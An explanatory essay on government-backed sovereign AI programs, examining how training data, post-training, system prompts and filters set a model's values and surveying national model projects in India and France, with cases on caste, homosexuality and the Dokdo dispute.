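# Sovereign AI programs and national control over the values of AI systems

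## What sovereign AI programs are and where a model's values come from

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to build or control AI computing capacity, models or data at home for stated national reasons. Companies in the United States and China have developed almost all of the highest-ranked AI models, and many other governments dislike depending on them. Some fear losing access in a crisis or want the jobs. Others object that a chatbot built in California or Hangzhou answers moral and political questions for people in India, France or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), who had no part in making it. Several governments therefore fund a national model, meaning a language model built or adapted under such a program and presented as the country's own. They say it should reflect national languages and values.

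Sovereign AI has no agreed definition. The most usable one comes from the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a public index of projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The index covers projects that meet three criteria. First, the government must contribute something material, such as money, land or computing time, under a documented instrument such as a law, contract or grant. Second, the project must have an explicit national aim, which can be security, the economy, or "cultural and linguistic preservation and fidelity". Third, the public contribution must be more than trivial. Where budgets are public, that means at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes the United States and China, laws with no investment behind them, and governments that only buy access to a commercial product.

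Other researchers define AI sovereignty as a capacity rather than a type of project. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls the concept "systematically underspecified" and adopts a similar definition. The difference matters for values because CNAS would not count a law telling every chatbot in a country how to treat some subject, even though such a law could greatly increase the state's control over what people read. CNAS would fully count a data center, which may not change any chatbot's answers.

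### From the internet to "your culture"

The term "sovereignty" came to AI from older arguments about the internet. China blocked foreign sites, restricted service providers and set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper. The European Union later adopted the term "digital sovereignty" for its own rule-making, including its data-protection law. Tanner and colleagues describe AI sovereignty as extending these claims from online content and data to chips, models and the other things a country needs to run AI.

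In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that governments would start protecting domestic AI companies and blocking foreign takeovers. His reasons were economic, military and scientific, and his main example was Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind. He mentions values only in passing, hoping that a stronger Britain would get its "economic interests and values" considered. In the long run he wanted AI to become a global public good, under something like a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations, which is very different from each country having a model with its own morals.

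Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer NVIDIA, did much to spread the cultural claim. He told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed sovereign AI, and repeated the message at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own report of the Dubai event, quotes him as saying, "It codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history." There "it" seems to mean sovereign AI. In the longer quotation in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, "it" refers to the data: "Your country owns the data; it codifies your culture." That claim is more modest, since a nation's books and records do hold much of its culture. But Huang also advised developing countries to codify that data into their own large language models, which assumes that a model preserves the culture in its data.

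Huang had a commercial interest in sovereign AI. Meinhardt and colleagues estimate that it accounts for roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent, of NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA has since edited its post, replacing "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country".

### What the programs buy

The index held 184 projects in 67 countries by June 2026, up from one in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Of these, 59 percent involve infrastructure, 32 percent a model and 9 percent data. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it made up 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026. Investment is concentrated in far fewer countries than the projects are, with nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total in the UAE and Japan. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* warns, however, that these totals mix announced intentions with money already spent.

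So most of these projects buy computing capacity, which doesn't determine a model's values. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud", for instance, consists of more than 4,000 NVIDIA processors in an Oracle cloud region. It can keep government data inside the emirate, but it would run an American, Chinese or Emirati model equally well, and the values in the answers would come from whichever model the operator loaded. The purchase may still be a first step, since a government needs processors to train a model of its own.

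### Text and base training

Societies differ on whether adult children must support their parents. A chatbot asked about this might stress duty, cite the local law, or call it a personal choice. Its developers can influence that answer at several points.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust until the model predicts well how a passage of text continues. The first and largest stage produces the base model, and someone has to choose the text before this stage starts. If the collection has a great many English-language advice columns but few sermons, novels and court judgments that treat support as an obligation, "that is up to you" becomes a more likely continuation.

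In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the link between training text and models' political opinions. They sampled the training text of three model families, including the UAE's Falcon, and compared the positions in the documents with those in the models' answers on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, and most base models already showed the pattern. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation does not show that different text would have produced different answers. The collections for base training overlapped little and their compilers had filtered them differently, yet all leaned the same way on every issue. This suggests that a government may find it hard to set a model's values by selecting web pages. The study covered only English, and a corpus in Tamil or Arabic might well lean differently.

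A base model learns general moral distinctions from such text, not only particular opinions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models and found that all of them had internal patterns matching each of the five "foundations" of a well-known psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later training strengthened or weakened these patterns but did not introduce them. A base model can therefore already distinguish loyalty from care, but it has no settled view on who should pay a father's rent. It has a spread of probabilities over possible replies, so when given the question about parents, it may continue as a forum post or an exam paper would.

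### Example answers

Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, narrows that spread. Developers usually begin by collecting questions with example answers and training the base model to imitate those answers. A developer who wants the chatbot to say that children owe their parents support can write that into the examples.

Fine-tuning on example conversations appears to have the strongest influence on a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 value-laden questions to Llama and Qwen models at intervals during post-training and recorded whether each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral. When trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, one small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral reply on immigration, with most of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, another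 popular set, hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 15 points. Neither set was designed to teach a view on immigration. The neutral tone probably came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had produced the WildChat replies. A national model trained on a foreign chatbot's answers can pick up the foreign developer's habits in the same way.

For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, wrote 25 rewordings of each question, and varied the share of training answers that followed one group. The models exaggerated the imbalance, so if 70 percent of the examples gave one group's answer, the trained model sided with that group on more than 70 percent of the questions where it matched either. On questions the examples had not covered,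 the shift was smaller and soon levelled off. A corpus in which most answers affirm a duty to parents would therefore probably produce a model that almost always affirms it, but leans only somewhat the same way on a related topic such as inheritance. A second round of training on a roughly even mixture returned every model tested to the middle.

### Preference training

Next, people or another model compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In the common version, developers train a separate reward model to predict those marks, then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from where it began. The ideal result has a simple form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out:

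new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the model entering this stage gives "it is their choice" four times the probability of "yes, they must". The two answers become equally likely when β times the reward advantage of the second answer equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. The starting odds always affect the result, so the second answer becomes more likely than the first only if β times its reward advantage exceeds that value.

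The reward model also inherits values, because developers normally build it from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues asked ten reward models to score every possible one-word reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma ranked "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. When the researchers trained their own reward models, it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference between the Gemma and Llama models, and those built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed after that many. The tests used single words, and the training runs used small models. Still, the choice between family and freedom is close to the subject of the question about parents, and a government that picks a base model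 for its price or performance also picks a starting point on that question.

Training on ordinary preference data seldom changes a model's opinions much. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets, which tend to express nearly the same values and differ in other qualities. When they used pairs that did conflict in values, the models' values shifted. Liu and colleagues found that a balanced set of comparisons changed a slanted model only slightly, and that recentering a strongly slanted one took a clear majority of opposing answers.

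Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that models reflect the sociocultural values of their creators, and suggests post-training is the more likely source because manipulation of web text on such a scale is improbable. That argument is weak, because text can carry values without anyone tampering with it. Post-training may easily overwrite a stated position on a known question while leaving subtler leanings from the base model in place, which would reconcile the experiments, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

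### Rules, prompts and filters

Developers also write long documents describing how a model should behave, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish theirs. A rule might say that on contested family matters the model should state the local law and then the main moral views. These documents affect the model mostly through the earlier steps, when developers use them to write example answers or to judge which of two replies is better. The public can read and argue with a published document, which they cannot do with a table of parameters.

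A system prompt is an instruction that a chatbot's operator places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An operator can write "You are an assistant for users in India; treat care of parents as a serious obligation" in a minute, without changing the model's parameters. How well the prompt works depends on how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt meant to override the opinions of one Llama model. It flipped 58 percent of answers when both stages of training had left the model neutral, and 2 percent when both had pushed it towards Republican answers.

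Operators who have a model's parameters can also change its internal activity while it runs. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used this method in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* to shift models' choices in everyday dilemmas without retraining. Success varied widely across three models and four target cultures, and steering a model along one cultural dimension also shifted it along the other. An operator who increased a model's respect for family obligation might unintentionally change its answers on other subjects.

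The output filter comes last. It is a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it. It could block answers that tell people they owe their parents nothing, but the model would still produce such answers, and any phrasing the filter missed would reach the user.

How many of these points a government can control depends on how it gets its model. If it rents one over the internet, it can write the system prompt, add a filter and do whatever further training the seller permits. If it starts from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify subject to its license, it can redo everything from the example answers onward, but it inherits the original text and base training. It can control every stage only by training a model from scratch, without another developer's parameters, and about 40 percent of the model projects CNAS tracks now do this.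 If the government releases its national model with open weights, anyone can likewise remove the filter and retrain the answer about parents.

At every stage somebody makes a choice. An engineer selects the corpus, a contractor writes the sample replies, and an official perhaps approves the rules. Together these people hold value-setting power, the ability to decide which judgements, refusals and priorities an AI system shows to its users. A sovereign AI program can move some of that power out of California or Hangzhou. Whether this gives more peoples a say over the values of AI, or only more governments and companies, depends on who makes the choices and whom they have to consult.

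## Five things "national values" can mean in a language model

In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration on AI sovereignty in Bangkok. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, they held that a country must own the creation of its AI models for the models to reflect its "languages, cultures, and values". *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) similarly groups a country's languages, culture and values into a single criterion for a sovereign model. Such phrases cover at least five different aims, and a builder can achieve one without attempting the others.

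| Aim | What counts as success | The right answer changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency in national languages | Native speakers find the writing natural, and the model works as well in their language as in English | Usage changes |
| Knowledge of history, customs and institutions | The model answers factual questions correctly and can apply a custom to a new situation | The facts or customs change, or scholars correct the record |
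| Typical moral judgements | Asked what is right, with no country named, the model answers as the country's people would | Public opinion moves |
| Compliance with law | Offering the model's answers to the public breaks no law of the country | A legislature or court changes the law |
| Agreement with the government | Where the government has a political position, the model gives it as the correct one | A minister changes the position |

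### How the aims come apart

People easily mistake a chatbot's fluency in Korean for knowledge of Korea. Chae and colleagues measured the two separately. They had native speakers rate each model's writing from 1 to 5, and they tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions from sources such as school and naturalization exams. One question was which of Dano, Chilseok, Hansik and Chuseok was not among the four major holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty (the answer is Chilseok). Exaone, a small model from the Korean company LG, scored 4.3 for its Korean but got only 45 percent of the Korean questions right. Meta's small Llama 3 model scored 1.7 for its Korean and still got 38 percent. The fluency scores are rough, because only 15 people did the rating across six languages, but the two models still differed much more in fluency than in knowledge.

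A model can repeat a custom without knowing it. *CultureForest* (2026) credits a model with a norm only if it marks the norm true and its negation false, so a model that agrees with everything fails. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models can apply what they know. One question asks whether it was acceptable for Sarah to eat with her left hand at a friend's home. In the hardest version, the model is told only that the friend lives in India and has to supply the norm itself. *The Culture Within* (2026) examines models that abandon a correct answer about a country when the prompt contains a false claim about its norms.

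A model could pass all these tests without endorsing any custom. It might warn a visitor to India that her hosts will disapprove if she uses her left hand, and also tell a left-handed child that she has done nothing wrong. Predicting people's opinions is also a form of knowledge. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models did badly, but even perfect estimates would show only that a model knew how strongly each society disapproves of behavior such as flirting, not what it would advise someone who wanted to flirt.

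That advice applies when the aim is typical moral judgements, and "typical" needs a definition. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes three kinds of pluralism proposed by the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, each of which implies a different definition. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers match the proportions in the population, so if 70 percent of a country thinks divorce is wrong, the model says so seven times in ten. Under Overton pluralism, it sets out the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it takes whichever perspective someone asks for, so it would hardly be national, since it would serve a Norwegian as well as an Indian. Officials who speak of national values probably just mean that the model should always give the majority's answer.

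Complying with the law differs from knowing it. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat language, culture and law as separate parts of a model's fit with a country, and warn that general-purpose models may assume the law of a dominant foreign jurisdiction. A chatbot that gives a tenant in Mumbai the rules for California lacks knowledge, but its operator hasn't necessarily broken any law. Compliance concerns whether the operator may lawfully publish an answer, for example one that defames someone or incites violence. Compliance doesn't require agreeing with the government unless the law forbids contradicting official positions. In a country with free speech, a chatbot may lawfully tell the foreign minister that he is wrong about a border, just as a citizen may.

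### A disputed border

South Korea controls a group of islets that Japan claims, called Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese. Suppose a user asks a Korean national model who owns them.

Much of the answer is a matter of knowledge, including who controls the islets, what each side claims and which documents they cite. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) uses BorderLines, a set of questions on disputed territories that records which country controls each one, so researchers can check that part of the answer. A model that followed public opinion would give opposite answers in Korea and Japan about who owns the islets, and neither would be a moral judgement in the usual sense. The law may dictate what a printed map must show without regulating what is said in conversation. A model built to agree with the South Korean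 government would answer that the islets are Korean.

Training a model to be fluent in a language may also give it a political position. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) put questions on Dokdo and three other East Asian disputes to Korean, Chinese and Japanese models in several languages, to separate each model's own leaning from the effect of the language. The Korean model's answers favored Korea's position even when the question was not in Korean, while the Japanese model's answers showed no clear leaning. Language also had an effect, and questions in Korean often drew answers that favored Korea. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that the language of a question changed how three AI systems assessed the war in Ukraine. This is probably because text in a language reflects the views of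 the people who write in it. A team that collects Korean text only to improve its model's grammar may therefore give the model a position on Dokdo that no official requested.

### Homosexuality where it is a crime

A young man in a country that criminalizes homosexual acts writes, "I am attracted to men. Is there something wrong with me?"

A fluent model answers in his language, though if the everyday words for gay people are insults, choosing a word is already partly a moral decision. A knowledgeable model can tell him what the law punishes, how the police enforce it and how families tend to react, which may keep him safe. If most people in the country think homosexuality is wrong, a model with their typical judgements tells him that there is something wrong.

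The criminal law doesn't require that answer. Banning an act doesn't ban discussing it, so a model could comply fully while telling him that he is neither ill nor wicked. Some countries also punish "promoting" homosexuality, and there the reassurance might be illegal. The government's position is separate from the law, since ministers can denounce gay people in harsher terms than the statute uses, or quietly decline to enforce it.

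India shows how suddenly law and public opinion can diverge. Its Supreme Court decriminalized consensual same-sex relations on 6 September 2018. *If Sabarimala Falls, It Will Not Fall Alone* (The Leaflet, 2026) quotes the court's statement that "Victorian morality must give way to constitutional morality". A model's account of Indian law would have had to change that day, while a model that followed Indian opinion would have had no reason to change until people's views did. The old ban was also a British colonial law, so a model that treated it as an expression of Indian values would have been following the values of Victorian legislators.

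### Caste in India

A father in India asks whether he should stop his daughter from marrying a man of a lower caste. Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy with the Dalits, officially called Scheduled Castes, at the bottom. Others historically shunned them as "untouchable".

Most Indians would tell him to stop her. In a Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent called it very important to stop women in their community from marrying into another caste, and majorities of all the major caste groups agreed. Scroll.in's *Untouchability still high in Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Delhi, finds survey* reports that 60 percent of adults surveyed in rural Rajasthan, and 40 percent in Delhi, favored laws against inter-caste marriage. Consistent with these views, only about 5.6 percent of households in the state of Telangana report an inter-caste marriage, according to Open's *Telangana Caste Survey Finds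 Inter-Caste Marriage Remains Rare*. In a national survey from 2011–12, described in NCAER's *Biggest caste survey*, 27 percent acknowledged practising untouchability in some form. Interviewers asked anyone who first denied it whether a Dalit could enter their kitchen or use their utensils.

The constitution takes the opposite side. Article 17, as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Article 17 in Constitution of India*, abolishes untouchability and forbids "its practice in any form". Article 15, in the text given by Human Rights Watch, bars the state from discriminating by caste and protects every citizen's access to shops, restaurants and wells. Neither article governs a father's opinion of his daughter's fiancé. Indian law lets the couple marry and lets him try to dissuade her, so a model could lawfully support him or not.

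### Surveyed values and public commitments

The caste question also requires distinguishing surveyed values from publicly committed values. Surveyed values are the judgements people give pollsters. Publicly committed values are principles that a country has adopted in a public and binding form, such as a constitution, and that its institutions must uphold even when most people disagree. These commitments are broader than the law a chatbot's operator has to obey. Article 17 doesn't oblige a chatbot to argue against caste, but a builder who took the constitution as a guide to India's values would probably want it to.

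A builder can't follow both the constitution and the survey on the father's question, because each example answer written for training either supports him or doesn't. A model that matched the survey would tell roughly two in three fathers, chosen at random, to stop the wedding. Liu and colleagues found that training exaggerates an imbalance in the examples, so the share would probably end up higher. There is also no single national figure that would be useful to match. Pew found that 82 percent of people in India's Central region thought it very important to stop men from marrying outside their caste, compared with 35 percent in the South. A model could instead describe both views and decline to choose, but that would treat caste equality as one opinion among several, which the constitution does not do.

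Surveys do have a strong claim, because they record what people think now, including people whose grandparents had no say in the constitution. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led its drafting, knew how far it was from ordinary life. He called Indian democracy "top dressing on Indian soil, which is essentially undemocratic", according to Seminar's *What is constitutional morality?* The main argument for public commitments is that they protect people whom the majority would treat badly. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that an AI system can reflect majority values and still seriously burden minorities. In the father's case, the burden would fall on the man his daughter wants to marry, who may be using the same chatbot.

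A builder that takes a nation's values from its constitution still has to decide whose interpretation to follow. Indian courts have developed a doctrine of "constitutional morality". A lawyer defending it before the Supreme Court in April 2026 described it as upholding liberty, equality, fraternity and pluralism even against popular morality (LiveLaw, 2026). The national government wants the court to drop the doctrine. Its Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, called the idea "vague and subjective" and argued that "morality" in the constitution's article on religious freedom means public morality (The Leaflet, *Should ‘Constitutional Morality’ be discarded?*, 2026). The case concerns, among other things, whether women of menstruating age may enter the Sabarimala temple. *Sabarimala case* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the court will probably rule by 18 December. If a builder deferred to the government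 on this dispute, the model would move towards popular opinion and away from the courts' reading of the constitution.

*Apertus* (2025) describes how the builders of Switzerland's national model wrote a charter based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and respect for cultural diversity, then asked Swiss residents whether they agreed with its principles. Residents generally did, so the builders did not have to choose between the country's public commitments and its residents' opinions. But people who agree on a principle can still disagree about how to apply it. Many Indians, for example, might endorse equality in a similar survey and still want to stop the wedding.

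### Which aims need a justification

Few people object to a chatbot that writes better Tamil or knows more Indian history. Tamil speakers benefit equally whether they support or dislike the government, and either way they can check the model's facts. But *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports fears that a model fluent in Romani could help the police eavesdrop on Roma people. Historians and governments also fight over what belongs in a national history. Someone can raise these objections about misuse or particular facts and still want the model to be fluent and accurate.

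The other three aims can conflict with the user's own judgement. A woman who rejects her neighbors' views on caste can reasonably ask why those views should shape the advice she gets. Compliance with law can be defended on the ground that the law binds everyone in the country, but the young man asking about his sexuality shows that this defense is weak when the law is bad. Agreement with the government brings the ruling party's views into private conversations with people who voted against it.

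The same budget can serve all five aims. A government needs text, processors and engineers to build a fluent model, and once it has them it can train the model on approved answers for little extra money. It can therefore win funding by pointing to the poor quality of existing models in the national language, which is often a real problem, and decide on the approved answers later with much less scrutiny. Lu and colleagues' guide includes both kinds of reason to build a model. One is better service for speakers of minority languages, which would be much easier to defend in a parliament, and the other is control over how a model handles "sensitive topics like history or national identity".

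Language budgets already serve other purposes. In 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years to promote its languages. Kayser-Bril writes that the government explicitly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America, and that its support for Catalan, Basque and other regional languages may help it outdo independence-minded regional governments. But not every language project is suspect. Slovakia has spent about €30,000 a year on its national collection of texts since 2002, long before chatbots could have been the reason for it.

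A government that wants only fluency and knowledge can pay for texts and tests that any developer, including a foreign one, may use. Singapore's SEA-LION team, for example, had to create new tests because languages such as Lao and Khmer lacked good ones. Producing texts and tests doesn't require an official to approve what a chatbot tells the father or the young man, so a legislature could fund this work and refuse to fund the rest.

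## What India, France and the United Arab Emirates are building, and why

India's government pays a dozen organizations to build models. France's government backs a private company owned mostly by other investors. In the UAE, state institutions build models themselves, as does a company chaired by the national security adviser. Officials in all three countries speak readily about sovereignty but seldom about how a chatbot should handle questions of values, such as what to tell a father who objects to his daughter's fiancé. The developers' staff mostly decide that, often under rules that the public can't read.

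### India

Most of the money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). A public call for model proposals opened in January 2025 and drew 506, according to the mission's website, IndiaAI. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament in July 2026 that the government had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones.

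Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, is the best known of the builders. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it unveiled Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, which have 30 and 105 billion parameters. According to its own account, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on processors that the mission supplied. Anyone may download them. The training text favored the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but Sarvam designed the models to process all 22 "scheduled" languages listed in the constitution.

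The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) values the state's support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, about $27 million, in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). Private investors, including the American firms Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed, had put in twice that by March 2026, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*. The government expected a stake of only 1 to 2 percent in return for the subsidized computing, as Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports. A stake that small would give the government little power over how Sarvam's models answer questions about subjects such as caste.

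BharatGen is closer to a public project, led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay with eight other public institutes. IANS's *India bets big on public digital infrastructure model for AI with BharatGen* (2026) puts its funding at ₹235 crore from the science department and another ₹900 crore from the IndiaAI Mission, although Business Today gives the second figure as ₹989 crore. BharatGen's Param2 17B model, which it showed at the same summit, supports all 22 scheduled languages. BharatGen gives the model away instead of running a public chatbot, so that ministries, courts, hospitals and banks can install it on their own machines and write their own system prompts.

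In the most recent release, on 26 November 2026, the ministry launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator from another company in the program. Its main novelty is a shared alphabet of 350 letters that covers 1,012 characters in 12 Indian scripts, so a model can apply what it learns from Hindi to Tamil. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the developers measured a 5 to 8 percent gain on Indian languages for the same amount of computing.

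#### What Indian officials mean by values

Official Indian statements mostly describe fluency and knowledge. The ministry said at the Chariot-1 launch that Indian models should meet the country's "technological, linguistic and societal requirements". PIB calls for systems "aligned with national priorities" and gives voice services, document processing and less reliance on foreign suppliers as examples. The phrase could also mean agreement with the government, but none of the examples suggest that. BharatGen's projects are consistent with the emphasis on fluency and knowledge. One of them, MahaGPT, answers questions in Marathi and English about the state of Maharashtra's administrative orders.

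Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, wants more than that. He says in Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that India must control its models' data, design and training, along with "the values embedded in post-training". He argues that models trained mostly on Western web pages carry assumptions about individual agency and social relationships, and he wants Indian models to reflect "India's own philosophical traditions and social realities". These two standards can conflict. Most Indians oppose inter-caste marriage, while India's philosophical traditions include both texts that rank people by caste and more than two thousand years of Buddhist argument against doing so. Someone writing example answers to the father's question has to choose among these, and Ramakrishnan's formula doesn't help.

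Contractors sometimes choose between a country's public commitments and the values its people express in surveys. Karya, a company that pays people across India to record and label speech, held workshops on gender bias in which women completed sentences such as "Sometimes I feel because I'm a woman, I cannot do ___." Its co-founder Manu Chopra told Shaastra that models shouldn't repeat such answers. Karya therefore gathers what communities say and tries to keep part of it out of the models. This fits the Indian constitution's promise of equality, and many people would agree with it, but no official told Karya to put public commitments ahead of surveyed values.

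#### Who writes the rules

The government's conditions for funding leave these choices open. According to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*, a model had to use "diverse and representative Indian datasets" and have safeguards for fairness and "ethical AI principles". The developer keeps the intellectual property, and the government gets a perpetual license for public use. Abhishek Singh, a senior ministry official, described this as "full autonomy to use it for public good" in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. The government can run the model, and a ministry could retrain its own copy, but the license doesn't cover how the company's version answers everyone else.

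Sarvam has written rules of conduct for its models but doesn't appear to have published them. Its technical account mentions an "internal model specification" that guided the safety training and was "inspired by public frontier model constitutions", meaning documents like Anthropic's. Starting from an American document may be sensible, since some rules, such as not helping someone build a bomb, suit both countries. Sarvam also says it covered "India-specific risk scenarios". Without the specification, Indian readers can't tell where the company departed from the American rules or which risks it considers specific to India. The team is small, with 30 to 40 employees working on the models and about 15 at the core, according to Business Today.

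Sarvam's own test of its Indian-language ability shows how far language can be separated from values. The company wrote 110 questions in English, on general chat, science, mathematics and coding, and translated them into the 22 languages. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write reference answers and Google's Gemini 3 to judge which of two models gave the better reply. Sarvam-105B won about 90 percent of the comparisons. That is good evidence of fluency, but Sarvam relied on questions first written in English and on American models to decide what counts as a useful answer in a language such as Tamil.

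#### Jobs, security and a quarrel over Chinese models

Vaishnaw told parliament that the mission was meant to create economic opportunities and jobs while dealing with the risks of AI, and he pointed to an IT industry with annual revenue of $300 billion and six million workers. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam makes a related argument about trade. In a speech described in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he said that India's heavy use of ChatGPT is nothing to be proud of. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this with the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. His objection would apply even if American chatbots reflected Indian values.

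Security became a stronger motive in 2026. In June, Shaastra reports, the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and Indian developers and analysts responded by calling for independent AI. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that by November officials were considering whether to tell critical government departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The navy wants its own model that can handle images, audio and sensor readings, according to iDEX's tender, *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*.

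Prestige is also a motive. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026), a former national auditor's account of the February summit, describes an India that wants to be a "rule-shaper and norm-setter" and no longer just a large market. At the summit, the home minister, Amit Shah, cited Sarvam as an example of why the future belongs to India.

In November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to its own models and to foreign ones, all running on processors in India. Some of the foreign models are Chinese, which triggered an online backlash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). Government officials defended the company, saying that public support had gone towards Indian models and that the commercial services were separate. Sarvam added that it had bought the service's processors with private money,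 according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that the episode shows what happens when a government picks champions without building an industry around them.

It also shows how little control the state gets for its money. A customer who chooses a Chinese model on Token Factory keeps their data in India but gets answers shaped by a Chinese company's training. In its response, the government treats this as a matter for Sarvam, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the program exists to give Indian users AI that reflects Indian values.

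### France

Mistral AI, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, builds France's leading models. Lightspeed, one of Sarvam's American investors, led Mistral's first funding round. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral. The French state holds a small stake through its investment bank, Bpifrance. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024), a survey of early national programs, notes that the government supported Mistral's 2023 fundraising and backed the company politically so that France would not fall behind.

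State help takes other forms too. In 2024 the government spent about $44 million on nearly 1,500 new NVIDIA processors for Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris that French researchers, startups and companies can use. The government has also become a customer of Mistral. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement for access to Mistral's models. In a television interview in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron urged viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT.

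#### French, European and commercial aims

France's aims are largely industrial and military. A 2018 report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, written to prepare the first national AI strategy, proposed concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defense. Its subtitle called for a "French and European strategy", and French governments have usually presented the two as one project, but they can diverge. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in warning that regulation that held back innovation would damage a country's prospects in AI. France was defending its companies against rules that other Europeans wanted partly to protect European values.

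"European values" often refers to how a company behaves rather than what its chatbot says. Chavez found that some European developers claimed to follow European values because their training methods protected people's privacy. Of the five aims a builder might have, this comes closest to compliance with law. A model could meet the strictest privacy standard and still express Californian views on every moral question.

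Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the stronger claim in April 2024, when he told *The New York Times* that AI models shape people's cultural understanding of the world, and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. He may well believe this, but like Jensen Huang, he had a commercial interest in saying it. The claim is also awkward for Mistral, which wants customers in many countries. A German ministry or a Moroccan bank wants a model it can adapt, and has no particular use for one with French opinions.

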